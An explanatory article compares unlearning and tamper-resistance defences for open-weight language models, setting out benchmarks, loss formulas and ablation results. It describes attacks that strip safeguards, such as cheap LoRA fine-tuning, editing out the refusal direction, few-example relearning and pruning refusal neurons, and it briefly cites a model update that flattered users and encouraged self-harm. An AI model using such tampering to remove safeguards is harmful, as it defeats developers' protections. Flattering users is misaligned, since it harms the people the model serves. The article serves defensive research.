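# Comparing unlearning and tamper-resistance methods for open-weight language models: why no benchmark covers all the method families

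## The problem: many defences for open-weight models and no common test

A large language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama series, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Researchers can study the internals of these models, small firms can adapt them, and users can run them without sending private data to anyone. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the most advanced open-weight models trail the best proprietary models by only several months.

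Releasing a model's weights changes the safety problem because the developer loses control of the model. A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, close accounts and withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. Filters released with open weights help honest users, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off. A defence that still works after release therefore has to be built into the weights, which attackers also have.

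The attacker's main tool is an ordinary one. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data: the model processes a batch of examples, an algorithm measures how far its predictions miss, and the weights shift slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. People fine-tune models for legal drafting or for languages that the original training neglected. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this cheap. It freezes a weight matrix $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and trains two thin matrices whose product serves as a correction:

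$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, setting $r = 8$ leaves 65,536 numbers to train instead of almost 16.8 million. Training fewer numbers also makes safeguards less expensive to remove. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than 200 dollars of computing, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safeguards.

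### Refusing and not knowing

Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse requests, such as those for help with a weapon, without removing the relevant knowledge. This makes refusal easy to undo. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, note that a small fine-tuning run, or a single edit to one internal direction, removes refusal and exposes the abilities still in the parameters.

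At least one developer now plans on that basis. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company decided to publish its Inkling models in 2026. Its staff fine-tuned variants to comply with harmful requests, tested them for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber ability, and found nothing beyond what existing open-weight models could do. The case for release therefore rested on what the models could do without refusals, and a developer whose model could do more than existing ones would need a different argument.

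Unlearning might protect open-weight models. It means training or editing a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge or behaviour. Li, Pan and colleagues argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) that someone who tricks an unlearned model past its refusals still gets nothing useful, because the knowledge is missing. They had in mind hosted models, which attackers can reach only through the developer's interface. Open-weight models are harder to protect, and early results on them were poor. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports Łucki and colleagues' conclusion that existing unlearning methods are about as fragile as safety fine-tuning, since both mostly hide knowledge. According to *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), a low score straight after unlearning can reflect suppression, and later training can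 bring the behaviour back.

### Removing Perl

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that cannot program in Perl but still writes good Python and Bash. Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, tried to do this with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. Perl is harmless, but it is a fair stand-in for a dangerous skill because it overlaps heavily with similar languages, much as dangerous biology overlaps with ordinary biology.

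The developer starts with two datasets. The forget set contains what the model should lose, here Perl code. The retain set contains material on which the model's behaviour should stay the same, here code in similar programming languages and general text. Utility is the model's performance on everything the defence should leave unchanged, including abilities the retain set doesn't cover. Proud and Fram allowed the share of programs that passed their tests to fall by less than 0.10 for Python and for Bash, and the model's prediction error on general text to rise by less than 0.05 nats, a unit of information.

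An attacker then tampers with the model. Tampering is any change to the weights or internal activations that weakens a safeguard, and a relearning attack is tampering that uses fine-tuning to try to bring back what unlearning removed. The attack budget limits the attacker's effort, measured in training steps, examples, computation, money or number of attempts. Once the attacker has used up the budget, the tester tests the model on Perl again to get the post-attack score.

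In five runs that edited a single layer, Proud and Fram removed about half or more of the model's Perl performance while staying within all their damage limits. Training on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance in all five runs. A test that didn't include this attack would have counted all five as successes.

Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to restore a removed ability or disable a safeguard by tampering with the model. It is a matter of degree, because no edit to the weights can stop an attacker with enough computing power from training a new model from scratch with the removed ability. Casper and colleagues therefore hope only to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues designed their method, TAR, to produce safeguards that survive hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

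### The usual yardsticks

Researchers cannot publish a test made of real weapons instructions, so they commonly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark instead. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so random guessing scores about 25%. Li and colleagues wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. They argue that a low-scoring model probably lacks what a malicious user needs, though a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine the pieces.

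Most experiments measure utility with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across school and professional subjects, or MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more answer options. MT-Bench tests conversation by having the model answer open-ended questions and follow-ups, which another language model grades. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a typical setup. The forget set consists of papers and documents supplied with WMDP, and the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A good result is a low WMDP score and an undamaged MMLU score.

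StrongREJECT measures compliance with harmful requests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 forbidden prompts and had a language model grade each answer:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with no useful content. Scoring empty answers at zero matters because Souly and colleagues found that attacks that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable. WMDP and StrongREJECT can easily give different results for the same model, because one that retains every hazardous fact but refuses every request does badly on WMDP and perfectly on StrongREJECT.

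### Six types of method and no full comparison

Researchers have proposed many defences. Casper and colleagues sort the existing tamper-resistant unlearning methods into six types, and the number of papers they cite for each type is a rough measure of how much research it has received.

| Type of method | Principle | Papers cited |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Delete weights tied to the unwanted ability | 2 |
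| Specialised training objectives | Change the quantity that training minimises | 2 |
| Activation noising | Scramble the internal activations that forget-set text produces | 5 |
| Training under tampering (adversarial training) | Simulate attacks during training and train against them | 11 |
| Meta-learning | Prepare the weights so that later harmful fine-tuning goes badly | 7 |
| Specially parameterised updates | Limit the form that weight changes may take | 1 |

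After the list, Casper and colleagues write, "Benchmarking work has yet to thoroughly compare all of these types of methods." They first released the paper as a preprint dated September 30, 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in March 2026. They left the sentence unchanged in the version they posted to the preprint server arXiv in August 2026. Many papers compare a few methods, and toolkits such as *TamperBench* (2026) run several kinds of attack, but no single thorough comparison covers every type of method.

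The family of specially parameterised updates has only one paper, so in practice a comparison concerns the other five families. Even these overlap. Casper and colleagues list TAR under both training under tampering and activation noising, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes it as meta-learning. If TAR did best on a benchmark, the result could count in favour of any of three families. A comparison of families therefore has to test the components of such hybrid methods separately, as well as the complete methods.

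Readers also cannot compare the methods from published results, because each paper uses its own attacks and limits, and developers tend to report much higher resistance than outside testers measure.

### Who would use the answer

A developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a model after training has to decide which safeguard to apply and whether the result is good enough to publish. Filtering the training data may work better, but it has to happen before training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts filtering's advantage over defences added after training at about tenfold against adversarial fine-tuning.

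How well a defence resists tampering could affect the release decision under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework, written for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, sorts models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release and a red zone for suspension. The risk that remains after mitigation depends largely on whether safety training survives further training. A defence might move a model from yellow to green whether its resistance was measured well or overestimated, and nobody can recall the weights after release.

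Evaluators need to know which attacks a credible test must include, and many developers currently run none. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation criteria, and most met none. The code of practice under the EU AI Act, as summarised by Tse and colleagues, requires adversarial testing from providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk, and regulators who read the results have to judge whether the attacker in the test was realistic. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with LoRA and one machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to a developer. Stopping the first two groups protects less than it seems, because a professional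 team can remove a model's safeguards once and post the result for everyone.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Proud and Fram wrote down the condition that a single defence must meet. Call the original weights $\theta_0$ and the defended weights $\theta$. Leaving out a term for numerical rounding, the condition is:

$$\Delta U(\theta;\theta_0) \le \epsilon, \qquad \max_{a \in A(B),\; f \in F} M_f\big(a(\theta)\big) \le \tau$$

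The left half limits the loss of utility to $\epsilon$. In the right half, $a$ is an attack from $A(B)$, the set of attacks that the budget $B$ allows, $f$ is a way of asking the test questions, and $M_f$ is the score on the removed ability. The highest score across all permitted attacks and formats must stay below the threshold $\tau$.

This criterion determines whether one defence passes. To compare defences, the tester varies the defence and keeps the starting model, target, permitted damage and attacker the same. The tester can then rank defences by their worst post-attack score at a given budget, or by the smallest budget that pushes the score past $\tau$.

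If any of the four differs between defences, the ranking may reflect that difference. A starting model that was weak at Perl has little Perl ability to remove or relearn. Some targets are also harder to remove cleanly than others. When Proud and Fram edited several layers at once, no configuration reached the Perl target without excess damage or broken output in more than two of five runs, while every configuration succeeded in at least two of five on facts about film directors, though the stopping rules also differed. Permitted damage matters too, because a defence that is allowed to ruin Python can remove Perl very thoroughly.

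The attacker's budget alone can reverse a result. Suppose one defence cuts the Perl score to 10% and another only to 30%, but fifty steps of relearning bring the first back to 70% and the second to 40%. The first defence does better with no attacker and worse at fifty steps. After five thousand steps, both might be at 90%.

Holding the attacker constant also means giving it the same resources against every defence and letting it choose its method, including an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Running one fixed attack on every model is not enough, because the result can depend on the attack. Proud and Fram compared ordinary refusal training with a version hardened against attacks that edit out the internal direction behind refusal. Under an attack of that type, the hardened models still refused 89% to nearly 100% of the time, and the ordinary ones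 never did. Under fine-tuning, all six models had lost most of their refusals by the first measurement, at eight steps. Hardening would therefore look decisive in a test that used only the first attack, but a test that used only fine-tuning would not distinguish the two kinds of training.

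## How the five families of methods work

*TamperBench* sorts defences into three groups by when they act. Two of the groups act during or after fine-tuning, which the developer of an open-weight model doesn't control. The third alters the weights before release.

Most methods in that group start from the same formula. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the standard unlearning problem as

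$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has lost the target ability, the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when the model behaves normally elsewhere, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts. Training repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers this sum fastest, which is opposite to its gradient. The families differ mainly in what $\ell_f$ measures and in whether it is computed on the current model or on a copy that a simulated attacker has tampered with. Pruning is the exception, because it deletes parts of the model without training it.

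### Pruning

A language model is a stack of layers, many of which contain thousands of neurons. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads, each neuron outputs a number, its activation. Pruning sets a neuron's weights to zero so that it contributes nothing. Engineers usually prune a model to make it smaller, so they delete the neurons that matter least, but pruning for unlearning deletes those that matter most to the target.

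Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, find those neurons by running both datasets through the model. For a neuron $n$ with activation $z(d)$ on data point $d$, they compute its importance to a dataset $D$ and then a score:

$$I(D, n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z(d)|, \qquad \text{score}(n) = \frac{I(D_f, n)}{I(D_r, n) + \epsilon}$$

$|D|$ is the number of data points and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron scores about 9 if its activation averages 0.9 on program code and 0.1 on ordinary text, and about 1 if it averages 0.9 on both. Pochinkov and Schoots delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, then repeat. They recompute the scores each time because other parts of a network sometimes take over the function of a deleted part.

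In the largest OPT model tested, an open-weight model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters, the method could cut accuracy on code by about 35% while reducing accuracy on general text by 5%. When it cut accuracy on code by 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. Separating Python from other programming languages was harder than separating code from ordinary prose, and a developer faces the same difficulty with Perl. The method needs very little compute, since scoring only requires running the model, and a single consumer graphics card was enough for all the experiments.

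Pruning involves no assumption about an attacker. Pochinkov and Schoots expected deletion to be more likely than other methods to eradicate a behaviour, but they did not measure how much retraining would bring it back, because retraining large models is expensive. An attacker might be able to undo the deletion, since the zeroed weights in a published file can be trained like any others.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, retrained small pruned networks. They took DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, and fine-tuned it to label names in text. They then ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names than to other words, and zeroed the top half. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining for two passes through the training data restored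 it to 0.915. The ability tended to reappear in earlier layers, often in neurons that had represented something similar before the pruning.

This is good evidence that pruned networks can recover what they lost, but weaker evidence about how much retraining that takes. Lo and colleagues retrained with the full procedure for the task, whereas a relearning attack might use a few dozen examples. Their pruning was also crude. It broke name labelling as a whole, while a developer trying to remove one hazardous subject would delete far less.

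Casper and colleagues cite two papers for the pruning family, this study of how pruning fails and one about removing backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model's training data to make the model misbehave whenever the trigger appears. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tried six ways of pruning a small model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Some of the model's components, called attention heads, carry information between words. The method that worked best against one kind of trigger removes the heads that matter *least* on clean data, in the hope that the backdoor is among them. It reduced the share of negative reviews that the trigger flipped from 41.7% to 31.7%. The researchers didn't try to remove knowledge or run a relearning attack, so anyone who wants pruning in a benchmark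 would have to start from something like selective pruning and run the relearning attacks for the first time.

### Specialised training objectives

The simplest forget loss runs ordinary training in reverse. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta; D)$ be the model's usual prediction error on a dataset, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives to each correct next token. Gradient difference minimises

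$$-\mathcal{L}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(\theta; D_r)$$

so the error rises on the forget set and stays low on the retain set. The trouble is that a logarithm has no floor. Once the model gives a forget-set token a probability of one in a million, pushing it down to one in a billion improves the loss as much as the fall from one in a thousand to one in a million did. Training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text, and those changes spill over into everything else.

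Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, adds a brake. It comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. NPO has only rejected answers, which it takes from the forget set:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f} \log\!\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

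$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the original model, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls the brake. Differentiating shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as reversed training, multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2 r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

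At the start $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so the two methods are identical. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the logarithm of an answer's probability has dropped by 50, $w$ is about 0.013 and training has almost stopped lowering that probability.

How much forgetting a drop of 50 represents depends on the answer's length. Spread over 100 tokens, it makes each token only about 40% less likely, whereas over 10 tokens it makes each one about 150 times less likely. Long answers can therefore escape with little change. SimNPO corrects for this by dividing by the length, and it also drops the frozen copy:

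$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f} \log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is an optional margin. Training needs less memory without the frozen copy.

Gradient difference and both versions of NPO specify what the model should stop producing, and leave open what it produces instead. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), by Gandikota and colleagues, gives the model a target. Let $p_0$ be the original model's probabilities, $s$ the text so far and $t$ a candidate for the next token. The target is

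$$p^*(t \mid s) \;\propto\; p_0(t \mid s)\left(\frac{p_0(t \mid c_-, s)}{p_0(t \mid c_+, s)}\right)^{\eta}$$

The prompt $c_+$ presents the text as an expert's, $c_-$ presents it as a novice's, and $\eta$ sets the strength. If the model gives a technical term a probability of 20% when imitating an expert and 1% when imitating a novice, the ratio makes the term 20 times less likely at $\eta = 1$, before rescaling. Training then moves the model towards these probabilities through low-rank adapters. A retain loss protects other subjects, and a fluency loss keeps the text readable when the erased subject comes up, so that the output reads more like an uninformed writer's than a broken model's.

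Training evaluates these losses on the current weights and does not simulate an attacker. They need about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, though NPO also needs a frozen copy of the model. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reversed training moves the weights along a new path rather than back along the one by which they learned the material, and it leaves the underlying representations largely intact. This would explain why relearning is easy.

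Timing may matter more than the choice of loss. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used plain reversed training, the crudest loss in the family, on medical text, but interleaved it with pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns from bulk text. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to match an unfiltered model's error as when the developer had only filtered the pretraining data.

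Casper and colleagues use this heading for a narrower group of methods. Their two examples both defend against reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, in which the attacker rewards harmful answers instead of supplying examples to copy. Their list omits NPO, SimNPO and ELM, presumably because it covers methods that aim at tamper resistance and these three aim at removal. A comparison still needs them, at least to measure how much the more compute-intensive families add.

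### Activation noising

For each token, every layer of the model passes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next layer. Activation noising applies the forget loss to these hidden states instead of to the model's output.

Li and colleagues published the best-known example, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), together with the WMDP benchmark. Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the hidden states at one chosen layer on text $x$, and $\theta_0$ for the original weights. Averaging over tokens, RMU minimises

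$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\,\big\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\big\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\,\big\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|^2$$

where $u$ is a random direction fixed before training, $c$ sets its length, $\alpha$ weights the retain term and $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector. On hazardous text, the chosen layer learns to output roughly the same meaningless vector whatever the text contains, so the later layers have nothing to work with. On retain-set text, the hidden states stay where they were. Fan and colleagues note that RMU updates only layers 5, 6 and 7. This protects utility, but they suspect that it also makes relearning easier, because an attacker can train every layer.

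The first stage of TAR uses a more thorough version, called Random Mapping. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues assign a separate random vector to each token and apply the loss at every layer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\Big[1 - \big|\cos\big(h_\theta(x),\, v(x)\big)\big|\Big] + \mathcal{L}(\theta; D_r)$$

$v(x)$ is the set of random vectors for the tokens of $x$. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so minimising this loss aligns the hidden states with the random vectors.

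RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, pursues the same aim for whole distributions. Its loss has the form

$$\ell_r(\theta; D_r) + \alpha\, d\big(h_\theta(D_f),\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) - \beta\, \mathcal{L}(\theta; D_f)$$

in which $d$ measures how far the hidden states on harmful text are from Gaussian noise, written $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. The last term raises the prediction error on harmful text, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. Rosati and colleagues had fine-tuning attacks in mind. Fine-tuning is quick when it can reuse features that the network already computes, and if harmful text looks like noise at every layer, the attacker has to build those features again.

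Representation rerouting, which its designers Zou and colleagues also call circuit breakers, doesn't use noise at all:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f} \max\!\Big(0,\; \cos\big(h_\theta(x),\, h_{\theta_0}(x)\big)\Big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\,\big\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|$$

Rerouting's forget term trains the model's hidden states on harmful material to point away from their original direction, and the penalty reaches zero once the old and new directions are at right angles. When the model starts a harmful answer, its hidden states should then change enough to make the rest of the answer incoherent. Casper and colleagues report that a model that knows nothing about biological threats can still answer questions about them when someone pastes a textbook into the prompt. Rerouting blocked this in the model as released, but the protection did not survive tampering.

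RMU and rerouting are designed to resist an attacker who writes prompts. RepNoise is designed to resist an attacker who fine-tunes the model, but its training loop never runs that fine-tuning. All of these methods take about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, plus an extra pass through a frozen copy of the original model when the loss uses that model's hidden states.

The information left in a model does not determine how fast an attacker can restore an ability. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this point with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A low value at release cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery, because a guarantee would also have to constrain the course of the attack. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers unlearn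 particular training images until accuracy on them was about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten images, brought that accuracy back to nearly 100%. Researchers do not yet understand the mechanism well, according to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). A developer who cannot predict an attack from the finished weights can still simulate it during training, as the two remaining families of methods do.

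### Adversarial training

Adversarial training alternates between two players. One searches for the most damaging change within a limit, and the other adjusts the model to withstand it. For attacks on weights, Fan and colleagues write this as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho}\; \ell_f(\theta + \delta;\, D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the weights and $\rho$ is the greatest length it may have. The inner maximum is the worst that such an attacker can do, and the outer minimum is the defender's training.

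Solving the inner problem exactly at every step would be far too slow, but a small change has an approximate solution. For short $\delta$, the forget loss is roughly $\ell_f(\theta) + \delta^{\top}\nabla \ell_f(\theta)$, where $\nabla \ell_f$ is its gradient. The worst change of length $\rho$ points straight along that gradient:

$$\delta^* = \rho\, \frac{\nabla \ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|}, \qquad \ell_f(\theta + \delta^*) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\, \|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|$$

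So guarding against the worst small change to the weights amounts to minimising the forget loss plus a penalty on its slope. The forget loss then stays low across a wide region around the model's weights, whereas ordinary unlearning might leave the model in a narrow minimum that a small change can escape. This technique is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which other researchers developed to make models generalise better. Each update computes the gradient of the forget loss twice, once to find $\delta^*$ and once at the shifted weights.

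Fan and colleagues added SAM to NPO, then tested whether 20 examples could restore the model's biosecurity knowledge. The WMDP score rose from 26% to 30%, compared with 43% for NPO alone, but the advantage shrank as they added examples. They set the radius to 0.01 because SAM helped little at 0.001 and interfered with unlearning at 0.1. A real attacker has no reason to stay within the radius used in training, so the method depends on the flat region extending beyond it.

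Booster, by Huang and colleagues, protects refusals with a similar calculation. Let $A(\theta)$ be the prediction error on safe answers and $H(\theta)$ the error on harmful ones, which the attacker wants to reduce. Booster minimises

$$A(\theta) + \lambda\left[H(\theta) - H\!\left(\theta - \alpha\, \frac{\nabla H(\theta)}{\|\nabla H(\theta)\|}\right)\right]$$

The bracket is the amount by which a single attacker step of size $\alpha$ would reduce the harmful error. If the step would reduce the error from 3.0 to 2.2, the penalty is $0.8\lambda$. At weights where the error would fall only from 3.0 to 2.9, the penalty is $0.1\lambda$. SAM's penalty depends on the harmful error after the attacker's step, while Booster's depends on how much the step reduces that error. Each Booster update requires three gradients, one on safe answers and two on harmful ones.

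Latent adversarial training (LAT), which Sheshadri and colleagues applied to persistent harmful behaviour, lets the simulated attacker change hidden states instead of weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; -\log \pi_\theta\big(y \mid x;\, h + \delta\big)$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is the safe answer, $h$ is the hidden states at chosen layers, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance $\delta$. The attacker takes several gradient steps to find a disturbance that makes the safe answer unlikely, and the model is then trained to give the safe answer despite it. The hope is that training against these disturbances also protects the model from many unforeseen attacks, whether through prompts or through weights.

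The attack rehearsed during training can also be the deletion of neurons. *Mask2Shield* (2026) describes a defence against people who find the neurons behind refusal and prune them. During training, the defence switches off the neurons most closely tied to safe behaviour and trains the impaired model to refuse harmful requests anyway. If this works, refusal no longer depends on a few neurons, and an attacker has to damage much more of the model to remove it. A search for pruning and safety would turn up this method, although pruning is the attack here rather than the defence.

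The attacks that methods in this family rehearse in training are all either short or confined to a small region. Casper and colleagues argue more broadly that each method trains against a narrow class of tampering, a limitation that also applies to TAR, and that a more varied set might give protection that generalises better.

### Meta-learning

Meta-learning optimizes how a model will respond to later training. Researchers normally use it to find weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps, but a defender uses it to find weights from which an attacker's fine-tuning makes no progress.

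Tamirisa and colleagues write TAR's objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(a(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}}\big)\Big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_r)$$

The attack $a$ is sampled at random from the set of training attacks $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$, and $a(\theta)$ is the model after that attack. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, $D_{\text{TR}}$ is data on the restricted subject, and the two $\lambda$s are weighting coefficients. The procedure for restricting hazardous knowledge in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is as follows.

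1. Apply Random Mapping to the original model.
2. Starting from the current weights, simulate an attack of 64 fine-tuning steps.
3. At intervals along the attack, compute the tamper-resistance loss on a separate batch of restricted text and add up its gradients.
4. Return to the weights from before the attack and compute the gradient of the retain loss there.
5. Update those weights with the weighted sum of both gradients, then go back to step 2. The loop runs 750 times.

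Step 5 uses an approximation: TAR treats the attack as a fixed displacement of the weights and applies the gradient from the attacked weights directly to the original ones. Computing the exact gradient of the post-attack loss with respect to the original weights would require differentiating through all 64 steps of the attack, which is infeasible at this model size.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ matters a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried the attacker's own prediction error with the sign reversed. The model learned to make this error rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the error stayed low later on, so the defense would hardly have hindered an attacker who kept training. They switched to entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and trained the model to keep it high after the attack. The attacker's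 error then stayed high throughout the simulated attack. In a separate test with 1,000 attack steps, it never fell below 7, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of roughly one in 1,100. For refusals, they replaced entropy with a DPO loss, so that the model should prefer refusing to complying even after harmful fine-tuning.

The retain loss also has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta; x) + \big\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x)\big\|^2\Big]$$

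$\theta_{G_0}$ denotes the weights after step 1. The second term keeps the hidden states on harmless text close to what they were when the loop began. Without it, accuracy on general knowledge fell from 54.9% to 49.6%.

TAR assumes an attacker who fine-tunes for perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 steps and has only a small fraction of the computation used for pretraining. The attacks simulated during training are much shorter, but lengthening them from 8 to 64 steps tended to make the model resist for longer. Resistance also depends on which attacks are simulated. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a type of attack that had broken an earlier version to the training set, the average WMDP biosecurity score after 28 test attacks dropped from 50.2% to 31.3%. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the category that includes LoRA, still defeated the final version.

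Simulating these attacks takes a lot of computation. With one 64-step attack per update, 750 updates require about 48,000 simulated steps, and training ran on eight data-centre graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Tamirisa and colleagues had already reduced the computation in two ways. They reuse points along a single simulated attack as if each were the end of a shorter one, and they compute the tamper-resistance loss at only some of those points.

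Henderson and colleagues proposed the idea before TAR, in their 2023 work on self-destructing models, which used small BERT-style networks. Their inner loop simulates an attacker adapting the model to a harmful task, and their outer loop raises the attacker's error while keeping the model easy to adapt to a desired task. TAR's simulated attacker recovered after a few steps because of this same reversed-error objective.

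### Where the families run together

TAR contains a noising method and a meta-learning loop, and Tamirisa and colleagues measured the effect of removing either one. Their scores are for biosecurity, where the undefended model scores 70.5% on WMDP.

| Version | General knowledge before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
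| Random Mapping only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 59.4% |
| Meta-learning loop only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 46.9% |
| Both (TAR) | 54.9% | 24.0% | 31.3% |

Noising alone lowers the score after attacks by 11 points, the meta-learning loop alone by 24, and TAR, which combines them, by 39. Most of the resistance therefore seems to come from the loop, though noising accounts for almost all the removal that a tester would see without an attack. TAR also lowers the general knowledge score by 12 points, compared with 5 for the loop alone, so part of its lead may reflect this greater damage.

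Other methods are also hard to assign to one family. RMU has a specialised training objective that acts on hidden states, so it fits two headings equally well, but Casper and colleagues list it under neither. They put self-destructing models under training against tampering, although Tamirisa and colleagues call the same work meta-learning. Casper and colleagues list GIFT, a defence for image generators, under both meta-learning and activation noising. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* divides the gradient-based methods differently. Its families include influence-based methods, which estimate how much each training example shaped the weights, and methods that restrict which weights may change.

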